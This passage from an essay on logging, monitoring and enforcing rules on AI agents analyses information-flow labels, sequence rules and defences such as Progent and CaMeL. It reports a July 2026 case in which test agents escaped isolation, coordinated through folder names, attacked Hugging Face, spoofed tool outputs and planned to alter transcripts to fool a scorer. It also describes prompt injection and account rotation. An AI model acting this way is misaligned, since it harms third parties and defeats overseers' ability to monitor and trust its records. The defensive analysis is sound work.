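The output inherits every label on anything in the model's context. Under this rule the digest would keep the "secret" label, and a check on the outgoing message could find it without analyzing the prose.

Inherited labels cause many false alarms. A summary that reads "the service restarted normally" inherits the label even though it reveals nothing about the key. If an agent reads a configuration file at the start of every repair, all its later reports are labelled secret, and so is anything another agent writes after reading one of them. Someone then has to remove labels by judging whether each text still reveals the protected data. Searching outgoing text for the key itself causes fewer false alarms, but it misses text that describes the key without copying it.

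The labels also have to persist wherever data is kept after a session ends. Azarafrooz lists many of these places in this table.

| Where state survives | How a later session picks it up |
|---|---|
| An agent's memory store or a search index | The agent retrieves notes or documents that match the new request |
| A scratch pad shared by several agents | Another agent reads it while working on the same project |
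| Files in a shared folder | An agent opens a file or attaches it to a message |
| Database rows | One tool call changes a row and a later query returns it |
| Queues of scheduled work | The stored job delivers text to whichever agent runs it |
| Environment variables, which are settings outside the program | The next agent loads them when it starts |
| A human reviewer | The person remembers earlier tickets when judging a new one |

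A reviewer's memory and an ordinary environment variable can't hold a label showing where their contents came from, unlike a database, where a company can add a column for it. The log therefore has to record each write and each read separately, so that an investigator can match them afterwards.

### Agent identifiers and tamper-evident logs

A log entry that names only "the deployment agent" may be too vague, because a company can run hundreds of copies of the same agent at once. Each run needs its own identifier, and the platform should assign it, since an agent that can choose its own identifier can also use another agent's. The tools' logs have to include the identifier too. If all the agents log in to a database with one shared password, the database records the same user every time, even if the agents' own software distinguishes between them.

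Investigators also need to know whether anyone has changed the log since the events. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and a small change to the text produces a completely different code. For each new entry rᵢ, the logging system computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the code stored with the previous entry, and ‖ means joining the two texts. If somebody edits entry 40, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all of them or simply delete the latest entries, so the operator has to send copies of recent codes to a separate system that the intruder can't reach.

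A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable but can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, a limitation that proved important in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a particular software flaw into a working attack on a test program. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and the internet, but some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. It also let three outside researchers investigate for six days, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.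 OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report.

The outside researchers found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

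The message board was in a repository that OpenAI ran to supply its agents with software packages. Agents left messages in folder names. Almost any shared system can carry state from one session to another, including ones like this that people wouldn't think to list as memory stores.

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package repository as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the messages, and acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Staff had read part of the record correctly three weeks before anyone connected OpenAI's agents to an attack on another company.

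Hugging Face found the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted detection uncovered the intrusion. Three days after the announcement, an alert at OpenAI revealed unusual activity on its own systems, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had found OpenAI's server name and the same outside storage account. These shared identifiers linked the two companies' investigations, each of which had found only part of what happened.

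#### What the investigators could reconstruct

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The company recovered the actions from logs that had survived on a code sandbox the attackers used. Its account refers throughout to a single agent ("the agent"), and OpenAI's internal records were needed to establish that there had been hundreds of agents.

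Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. The board held 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, from which they identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow an idea or an assignment from one agent to the next. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

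They also checked how complete their records were by taking 100 random messages and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because a reset of an agent's working environment erased its recent history. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact time.

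The choice of records also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the known intrusion steps. After the researchers pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agent had come into contact with the message board. A search for known attack steps tends to miss steps that investigators don't already know about, so it would have been a poor basis for counting participants.

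The agents were hard to identify. OpenAI had given many of its test workloads the same credential for the package repository, so the credential could not be used to tell agents apart. OpenAI removed it only after an earlier break-in. On the board, the agents used names they had made up, often based on their tasks. Two important agents with the same task both called themselves PHASEONE followed by a number, and Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project.

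The researchers used an estimated $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, mostly on AI agents that read the transcripts for them. These agents made errors. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. People could not have read the material in the time available, so the conclusions depend on agents that the researchers call "often-unreliable".

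#### False entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which agents had found a way to run a different command from the one displayed. In one case the displayed command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests like this one, and the preparations were visible earlier in the transcript. The researchers expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their automated search missed some cases.

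OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. That is hard to reconcile with the findings of Wijk and colleagues, who say that the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained outputs that agents had altered. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read some other record. Either way, a hash chain would have protected the false output along with the rest of the log. To expose it, an investigator needs a second record from somewhere the agent doesn't control, such as the machine that received the command.

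Someone could also have altered the messages after they were posted. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The researchers think it unlikely that anyone changed the messages in a way that mattered, but they could not rule it out. A tamper-evident log with codes stored elsewhere would have shown whether the messages had been altered.

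At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved the task. In the cases the researchers examined, the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer rather than people. A company that grades agents on their logs gives them a reason to falsify those logs, whatever it intends to do with the logs later.

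### Prompts and logs as evidence of intent

Azarafrooz argues that a monitor with limited storage and attention should concentrate on prompts rather than actions. A request to summarise a configuration file and post the summary to a web address is a plan in plain language, while a log of the resulting file reads and network connections contains only traces of that plan. Azarafrooz supports this argument with the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory.

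Let G be the attacker's goal, I the prompt, E what the agent does and L the log of events afterwards. Azarafrooz assumes that they form a chain in which each depends only on the one before:

G → I → E → L

The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. For any such chain, the theorem gives

I(G; I) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

Each step can lose information about the goal but can't add any. Azarafrooz concludes that information about the goal is "provably maximal" at the prompt and that no analysis of the log can recover what earlier steps lost.

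The theorem is correct, but the chain describes many agents poorly. It requires that once we know the prompt, the agent's actions and the log give us no further information about the goal. This condition fails in a simple example. Suppose a user is equally likely to want a public file or a protected one. The user asks the agent to list the two files, and the agent does so in random order. The user then writes "send the second one".

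The prompts contain no information about which file the user wanted, because either could have been second. The log records which file the agent sent, which identifies the one the user wanted. So I(G; I) is 0 bits and I(G; L) is 1 bit, the opposite of what the inequality implies. The chain failed because the second prompt depended on a tool result as well as on the goal. Most long agent sessions contain exchanges like this, since people read what the agent finds before deciding what to ask for next.

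The chain also fails when instructions come from outside the conversation. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them when an innocent user asks for a summary. A monitor that reads only user prompts has no evidence of the attack, because the attacker's goal appears only in the retrieved text and the agent's later actions.

Tool results can also contradict false claims in a prompt. Many criminals in the Cisco Talos logs claimed to own their targets. If an agent looks up who owns an address and finds that it belongs to a government ministry, the log then contains evidence about the goal the user wrote the prompt to hide.

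The Hugging Face incident is even harder to fit into the chain, because no person had the goal of attacking Hugging Face. The agents' original prompts were ExploitGym tasks, with an instruction to use only the specified flaw. Assignments to join the attack came later, in messages from other agents. A monitor could have found these assignments by treating every message that reached an agent as a prompt, but it would have had to record what the agents read from storage, as a log of actions does.

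There is also a simpler reason to doubt that the inequality favours prompts over logs. A monitor can keep both, and the information in the pair can never be less than the information in the prompt:

I(G; I, L) ≥ I(G; I)

The theorem is a good reason to keep prompts, but it doesn't justify ignoring what happened afterwards. It also assumes an ideal reader. A real reader may do worse with more text, and that limitation deserves more weight than the theorem when deciding what to send it. Azarafrooz's benchmark doesn't settle this, because it compares ways of reading prompts and doesn't test a monitor that reads action logs.

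Azarafrooz's stronger argument is that a prompt can be checked before the agent does anything, whereas a security team may not query its logs until hours after the damage. This is a reason to check early, but a proposed tool call can also be checked before the tool runs.

### Monitoring sequences of actions

Once the records exist, a monitor can look for suspicious sequences. Mytton's example is an agent that reads a customer's record, checks an invoice, applies a credit and sends an email. A company may permit each of these actions, but the combination of reading sensitive data, moving money and then contacting an outsider deserves attention. A simple rule could flag any agent that reads a protected file and later sends a message outside the company. Without lineage, though, the rule would also flag every agent that reads a protected file in the morning and answers a supplier in the afternoon.

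After the July incident, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring to training and testing of its most advanced models, aiming to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors examine tool actions, sequences of activity and any available reasoning for behavior such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around security controls. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI gives no false positive rate. It also made the claim after studying the attack in detail, and detecting an incident the designers had not already studied would be a harder test.

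OpenAI also says that the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' outputs as unsafe. But ExploitGym's tasks involve attacking software, so a classifier that flags hacking would flag an agent doing the test honestly as well as one attacking a real company. Telling these apart requires a record of each action's target and of what the agent had permission to access.

#### Written reasoning as a record

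Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and in this incident that text was unusually informative. It is also the main reason accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face, working from recovered actions, inferred that the attack aimed to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes it in similar terms. Wijk and colleagues read the messages and the reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution to steal. Downloading a private dataset is consistent with either motive, so the motive could not be determined from the action log alone.

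Written reasoning is useful only as long as models write down what drives their behaviour. The agents that planned to alter their transcripts made no apparent effort to disguise this in their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, so the models have not learned to tailor it to whoever might read it. A model that had learned to do so could write harmless-looking reasoning while taking the same actions.

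Assaraf would leave out the reasoning and rely on inputs, permissions, actions and consequences, which a company can observe from outside the model. That is probably enough to assign responsibility, but without the reasoning, investigators in July would have had a less accurate idea of what the agents were trying to do, and so of what they might try next.

OpenAI aims for its new monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. That might have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. In the five-step leak, the last action is a single message, which would be sent before anyone opened the alert.

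## Enforcing rules on agent actions

The company needs software that can block the last message of the five-step leak. A policy enforcement point can do this because it sits between an agent and its tools, and no action runs without its approval. If the report agent tries to send note 2, the summary of the configuration file, to an outside address, the message goes out only if the enforcement point approves it.

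1. The agent proposes the action. It names a tool and supplies the arguments, here a recipient and a text. At this point the tool call is only a request, and other software has to carry it out.
2. The rule engine reads the relevant facts: which agent is asking and for whom, who would receive the message, how sensitive the text is, and what the same agent or employee did earlier.
3. It compares these facts with its rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.
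4. If the answer is yes, the enforcement point makes the call itself, with exactly the arguments it checked.
5. It records the decision and the rule behind it, whether or not the call went ahead.

An agent with the mail server's password could bypass these controls. Agents should therefore hold only scoped credentials, which work for a limited purpose, such as reading one database without changing it. Assaraf, the Coralogix chief executive, told Help Net Security that agents in his company's design never receive unrestricted credentials. He contrasts this with putting the restriction in the system prompt, which a model may not follow. He cites a cybersecurity test of Google's Gemini in which a configuration error gave the agent internet access, and it entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. Assaraf argues that network isolation, a list of permitted targets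 and scoped credentials should have been in place regardless of the model's instructions.

Requiring a person to approve every action is the safest setting, but Assaraf says that in a live production system it made agents nearly useless during incidents, because they could not do basic investigation. He would let read-only queries within an approved scope run automatically, check reversible changes more closely, and require approval for irreversible ones. Under that scheme, the first four steps of the leak would probably run without approval. A person would then review the fifth, but if the approval screen showed only a short technical report and a supplier's address, that person would have no more evidence than a stateless check.

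### Rules on actions, sequences and data

The simplest rules examine only the proposed call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a rule that checks whether the recipient of a proposed money transfer is a verified family member and, if not, prompts the user to confirm. A rule like this is easy to write and test, but every step of the leak would pass it, as it passed the stateless checks, because the rule examines each call in isolation.

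A sequence rule also depends on earlier actions. The rule "After reading protected data, send nothing outside" can be written as a state machine with two states and a list of the events that move the system from one to the other.

| Current state | Any other action | Read protected data | Send outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Stay clean | Become exposed | Allow, stay clean |
| Exposed | Stay exposed | Stay exposed | Block |

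The next table shows two runs of the leak through this machine. In the first, the company keeps one state for the employee across all sessions. In the second, it resets the state at the start of each session.

| Session | Action | History kept | History wiped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | List the project's files | Clean | Clean |
| B | Read the database schema | Clean | Clean |
| C | Read the protected configuration | Exposed | Exposed until the session ends |
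| D | Summarise note 1 | Exposed | Clean |
| E | Send note 2 outside | Message blocked | Message sent |

Both runs use the same rule, but it fails in the second because no session contains both the protected read and the outside message. Keeping the history takes little storage because the machine has to store only one bit per employee, whereas the monitors that reread whole conversations need all the text.

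The company also has to decide whose history to keep. In the leak, the deployment agent read the configuration and the report agent sent the message. If the company kept a separate state for each agent, the report agent's state in session E would not include the read, even if every state carried over perfectly between sessions.

#### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) deals with the same problem in finance. An analyst who advises companies must not use inside knowledge of one to advise its competitor. The model groups each company's files into a dataset and puts competitors' datasets into a "conflict of interest class". A new analyst may open any dataset. If she opens Oil Company A's first, the system refuses her Oil Company B's, and vice versa, but she may still open a bank's. The file and the analyst's job title aren't enough to decide access, so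 the system needs a table of who has already opened what.

Brewer and Nash insist that the system keep one history for each human user. If it kept a separate history for each combination of user and running program, an analyst could read both oil companies' files by opening them in different programs. Starting a new AI session gets around the rule in the same way if the monitor keeps a separate history for each session.

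Brewer and Nash also found an indirect leak. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and the bank, and another can read those of Oil Company B and the bank. If the first copies oil data into the bank's files, the second can read it there, although neither has opened a forbidden dataset. The shared notes in the five-step leak pass on data in the same way. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash forbid anyone to write to one company's files while able to read another company's undisguised data.

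*On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) objects that the original model lets a user write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Kessler's version adds further walls as information spreads. Any history kept per user has a similar drawback for agents. Once an employee's agent has read the configuration, the state machine also blocks an email to a supplier about an unpaid invoice.

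#### Labels that travel with the data

A data-flow rule avoids that problem by following the information rather than the person. FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, can label each piece of data with the set of people allowed to read it. When a model combines several inputs, only people allowed to read all of them may read the output:

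R(output) = R(input₁) ∩ R(input₂) ∩ … ∩ R(inputₙ)

A rule can then allow a message to recipient r only if r is in R(text). If Ana, Ben and Carla can read one input, and Ben, Carla and Dev can read another, the agent may send text based on both only to Ben or Carla.

In the leak, only the deployment team may read the configuration file. Note 1 and note 2 inherit that restriction, so the rule blocks the outside address in session E. The rule works even if a different employee makes the last request, and it needs no record of session C, provided that the company stored the label with each note. The invoice email goes through because nothing in it came from the file. Harmless summaries still cause false alarms, as they do with any inherited label.

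### What a monitor can enforce by watching

Some of those false alarms are unavoidable for any monitor of this type. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. It shows that such a monitor can enforce only rules that meet three conditions.

First, it must be possible to judge each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other possible runs. Second, nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If P(τ) means that the steps τ comply with the rule, then

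not P(τ) implies not P(τσ), for every continuation σ

Third, every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. "No outside message after a protected read" is a safety property, and Schneider's paper uses almost the same two-state machine as an example. Basin et al. (2012) confirm that access rules based on history are also in this class. "The agent must eventually deliver the report" is not, because the agent may still deliver it at any point in an unfinished run.

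Secrecy in the strict sense fails the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a file of access keys and then posts "status normal" on a public page. The post reveals nothing if the agent would have written it whatever the file contained, but it reveals something about the file if the agent writes it only when the keys are still valid. A monitor that watches only the actual run cannot distinguish these cases, because the steps are identical in both.

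A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking every public post after the read. Schneider notes that making an enforceable rule stricter preserves its protection but may forbid harmless runs, and the strictest rule forbids everything. Better tuning can reduce the number of harmless messages a company blocks, but it can't make a rule about reads and posts an exact test of whether a secret got out.

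Costa and colleagues reach a similar result for labels. They find that tracking labels during a run can enforce safety properties and "explicit secrecy", which roughly means that the agent doesn't pass protected data along directly. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover everything an observer might infer from the agent's choice of actions.

Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor observes every relevant action, can stop the program, and is out of the program's reach. He warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some hidden deep in the system, and that the rule must cover them all. OpenAI's agents left messages in folder names, so the rule would have had to count creating a folder as sending a message. The agents also gained administrator rights over the system, so they could have tampered with a rule engine running on it.

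### Four systems and their tests

Researchers usually test these defences against prompt injection. In AgentDojo, the most common benchmark, an agent does everyday tasks in banking, travel, office software and Slack, with hostile instructions planted in the material it reads. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the planted task.

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for each task. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice.

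At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post on Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so the call fails and the agent finishes its real task.

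The danger is that the planted text also reaches the model that updates the rules. Progent therefore passes every update to a solver, a program that can decide by logic whether one set of rules is contained in another. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules would allow, the update takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any update that would allow a new call needs approval. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests did.

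On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten scenarios, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced the ASB rate to 0%.

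These tests imitated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion the solver found. That makes the low rates more impressive, but it also means they measure how well GPT-4o writes rules rather than how much the solver helps. Rules written from the user's request alone, with no later updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious address.

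#### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. A privileged model writes a plan using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the rules before every tool call. If a planted instruction changes the address a file should be sent to, the interpreter can detect that the new address came from an untrusted page.

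Checking where data came from goes further than limiting which tools an agent may use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent confined to permitted channels can still send stolen data in a plausible email if email is permitted. A check on the data's origin can block that email and allow an ordinary one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Shi and colleagues, who built a competing system, say CaMeL reduces the agent's usefulness and requires changes to the agent's internal design.

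FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If an agent summarising project emails reads one from a stranger, its whole context becomes untrusted, and a strict rule would then stop it from sending anything. FIDES avoids this by storing the email under a variable name and giving the planning model only the name. When the planning model needs information from the email, a separate model without tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, but a hostile email might still make the answer wrong.

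With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off, so the protection came from the rules and not from the hidden variables. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic agent, so the gains are probably relative to a basic agent limited by the same strict policies.

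#### AgentSpec

Each rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, a check and a response, which may be to stop, ask the user, take a substitute action or have the model reconsider. Its tests start from risky requests rather than planted instructions, so they are closer to the case of a malicious user.

Wang and colleagues report that rules written by hand caught over 90% of unsafe programs in a test of coding agents. Added up across categories, their results show that the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agents tried to run, or 79%. This share is lower partly because in two categories the agents ran code but didn't do the risky thing requested. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, about one in six. These included all four that listed sensitive files. Listing them is much like the first step of the leak, but the reviewers had no later steps to connect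 it to.

For household robots, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. The share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

| System | Attacks or unsafe actions | Ordinary tasks completed | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo: 1.0% succeed, down from 39.9%. ASB: 3.9%, down from 70.3% | About as many as without it | A language model for each task; people can add fixed rules and approve expansions |
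| CaMeL | AgentDojo: nearly none succeed | Comparable, though Shi and colleagues say fewer | Developers set policies; a model writes only the plan |
| FIDES | AgentDojo: none succeed with suitable policies | 8% more than a basic agent with GPT-4o, 16% more with o1 | Developers set policies and label data sources |
| AgentSpec | Over 90% of unsafe programs caught | Robots: 54.26% of safe tasks, down from 58.62% | People, or o1 in a separate test |

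AgentSpec's figures can't be compared with the others because it was evaluated on a different test. Even on AgentDojo, small differences between results mean little, because Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that steered the agent towards a particular legitimate hotel. No rule on tool calls could have distinguished that booking from a good one.

### Rules that need no guess about intent

A monitor that reads conversations has to estimate the user's intent, whereas the sequence rule blocks the message in session E whether the employee is a spy, a victim of prompt injection or just in a hurry. The same facts always produce the same decision, so a company can test a rule before using it and explain a block afterwards. False claims also have much less effect. The fraud operator in the Cisco Talos logs wrote in the agent's notes that all targets were "pre-approved", but a rule engine that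 checks a separate list of targets would never read those notes. Somebody still has to keep that list accurate, which means verifying users' authority.

This advantage shrinks when a model writes the rules, because writing them still requires a guess about intent. Progent assumes the user is honest, FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted, and CaMeL takes its plan from them. Trusting the user makes sense for prompt injection, where the attacker is someone else, but in the five-step leak an employee asks for every step. Given the request "post the summary to this address", Progent's model would probably write a rule that allows it.

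FIDES would block the post if its policy covered who may read the file, because the employee's request doesn't change the file's label. Progent can also block it with a fixed company rule against outside recipients. It applies fixed rules first, and rules written for a single task can't override them. Most of the protection against a dishonest user therefore comes from rules written before the request.

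### Missing rules and harmful combinations

Both people and models miss cases when they write rules. In the AgentSpec study, rules written by o1 caught 87.26% of risky code, but they often covered only situations close to the examples it was given. A rule meant to protect important configuration files might cover only the files named in the examples and let an agent delete similar ones. Other rules were too broad. When asked for a rule against dangerous pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Its rule for avoiding collisions made a self-driving car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the handwritten version adjusted the following distance.

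*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly argues that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. It also warns that hostile text in a tool result may loosen the rules during an update. The solver detects the loosening, but the approver still has to refuse it.

Even a complete set of rules for single actions can permit a harmful combination. Progent's solver prevents the set of allowed calls from growing without approval, but it doesn't examine what those calls could achieve together. Rules that let an agent read the configuration and email a supplier also let it email the configuration to the supplier. A company can add sequence rules, but only for the combinations it has thought of. Progent also doesn't check text answers, so it misses a chatbot that explains a dangerous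 procedure over ten turns and an assistant whose many harmless answers add up to a chart of the organisation, since neither makes a tool call.

### Actions beyond the enforcement point

An enforcement point controls only the tools connected to it. End users can add Progent to an existing agent as a proxy, a program that relays the agent's traffic, without changing the agent's code. But the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent. Developers with access to the agent's code can protect those tools by adding Progent to it in a few lines. Attackers who run their own agents, like the operator in the Thai finance ministry case, won't install either version.

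Some tools are also too broad for simple rules. "Run this Python program" is one tool call, but the program may read files, contact websites and delete data. AgentSpec searches the program's text for risky operations. One rule flags a program that fetches a page from outside an approved list and then prints or saves the contents. A text search can miss some risky operations because the same operation can be written in many ways, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. CaMeL's interpreter has a related weakness because its plans use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features such as values whose type can change while the program runs make it hard to guarantee where information will go, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

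### Where the check is placed

A good rule can fail because the check doesn't receive the facts it needs. Yuki Matsuzaki tested this in *Securing AI agents* for Datadog, a monitoring company that sells one of the two products compared. In the test, a user asks an agent to summarise a bug report. The report contains a planted instruction to call another tool, which returns a secret, and to include the secret in the reply.

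In the first setup, Amazon runs the agent through its managed service, Bedrock Agents. The developer's code runs only when the agent uses a tool, and it receives the tool's name and arguments but not the conversation. It can search the tool's output for something that looks like a secret, and in the demonstration it found one. But without the conversation, it can't check whether a request to summarise a bug report gives the agent any reason to fetch a secret.

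In the second setup, the developer runs the agent's loop and can add checks before the model's first call, before each tool call, after each result, and before the final answer. Datadog's check flagged the planted instruction in the bug report, then the proposed call to fetch the secret, and then the secret in both the tool's output and the final answer. Matsuzaki turned blocking off in both setups to observe the whole attack, so the demonstration shows what each check could detect in a single case chosen by the vendor.

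The six checks in that exchange took between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds each, more than ten seconds in total, while AgentSpec's rules took under three milliseconds to evaluate. The delay adds up when an agent makes dozens of tool calls, which favours fixed rules wherever a company can state in advance what it wants to forbid.

Enforcing a sequence rule also requires much less than the full conversation. Even code that receives one call at a time could block the message in session E if each tool's check could read and update a shared record of whether the employee had been exposed to protected data. Each call would have to carry a reliable identifier for the employee.

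## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

A company that runs agents for its own staff can tell which sessions belong to the same user, because it issues every login. A provider that sells a model to the public sees only accounts, and one actor may hold many of them. Before the provider can apply a rule or a memory across accounts, it needs linkage, meaning evidence that separate sessions or accounts belong to the same actor or task. This evidence can come from identity signals, such as a payment card shared by two accounts, or from content signals, such as similar requests from two accounts.

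### Why an account is not an actor

Every identity signal can mislead in two ways. It can join strangers, and it can fail to join accounts that one actor controls.

| Signal | Evidence of a link | Why strangers may share it | Why one actor's accounts may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Sessions under one login | Colleagues share a login, or an intruder steals it | The actor registers more than once |
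| Payment | The same card or billing details | An employer pays for a whole team | The actor uses several cards, some perhaps stolen |
| Device | The same machine or browser settings | People share a library or family computer | The actor works from several machines |
| Network | The same internet address | An office or university uses one address for everybody | Proxy services relay the traffic through other addresses |
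| Timing | Accounts that are active together or take turns | People in one time zone keep similar hours | Software spreads the work over the day |

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, ran more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says they wanted the answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output. Each account averaged under 700 exchanges, a number that a busy ordinary customer could also reach. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the companies used commercial proxy services, and that Anthropic attributed each campaign using correlated IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

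In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied the underlying problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers cooperate without a central operator. He distinguishes an entity, which is a person or machine, from an identity, which is the name it presents to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities. Douceur shows that without a trusted authority to certify identities, such attacks can be ruled out only under unrealistic conditions.

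His argument starts from the premise that two strangers can directly show they are distinct only by doing something together that one of them could not do alone. For example, a network might require every identity to solve a hard puzzle within the same minute. An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ρ identities. If the network tests identities at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of them by reusing the same computer for each test. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help much. If a new identity needs q members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets q false identities accepted can admit as many more as it likes.

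An AI provider is a central authority, so Douceur's result doesn't make its task impossible. But a sign-up check establishes only what it tests, so a code sent to a phone shows only that the applicant can receive messages at that number. If the provider keeps no list of used numbers, one phone can confirm any number of accounts in turn, just as one computer can solve any number of puzzles set at different times. If it does keep a list, the attacker needs a new number for each account, and their budget limits how many accounts they can open. Douceur also warns that systems can rely on an outside authority without anyone noticing. For example, identifying machines by internet address depends on how others allocate the addresses, and can become less reliable if they change that practice.

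Stronger checks make it harder for an attacker to rotate accounts. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that the attacker must keep finding new means of payment and verification, and that the rotation may look unusual. They suggest that providers could eventually use the identity checks that the law already requires of banks.

### What one user's history reveals

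The experiments assume that the provider can attribute every query to one user. They test how much splitting a task helps an attacker, and whether the user's history reveals the attacker.

This required questions that a freely available model could not answer and the guarded model would refuse. Otherwise, the attacker would gain nothing from using the guarded model or would have no safeguard to evade. WMDP, the benchmark Glukhov and colleagues had drawn on, was unsuitable because Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions. Brown and colleagues therefore made a new set by filtering.

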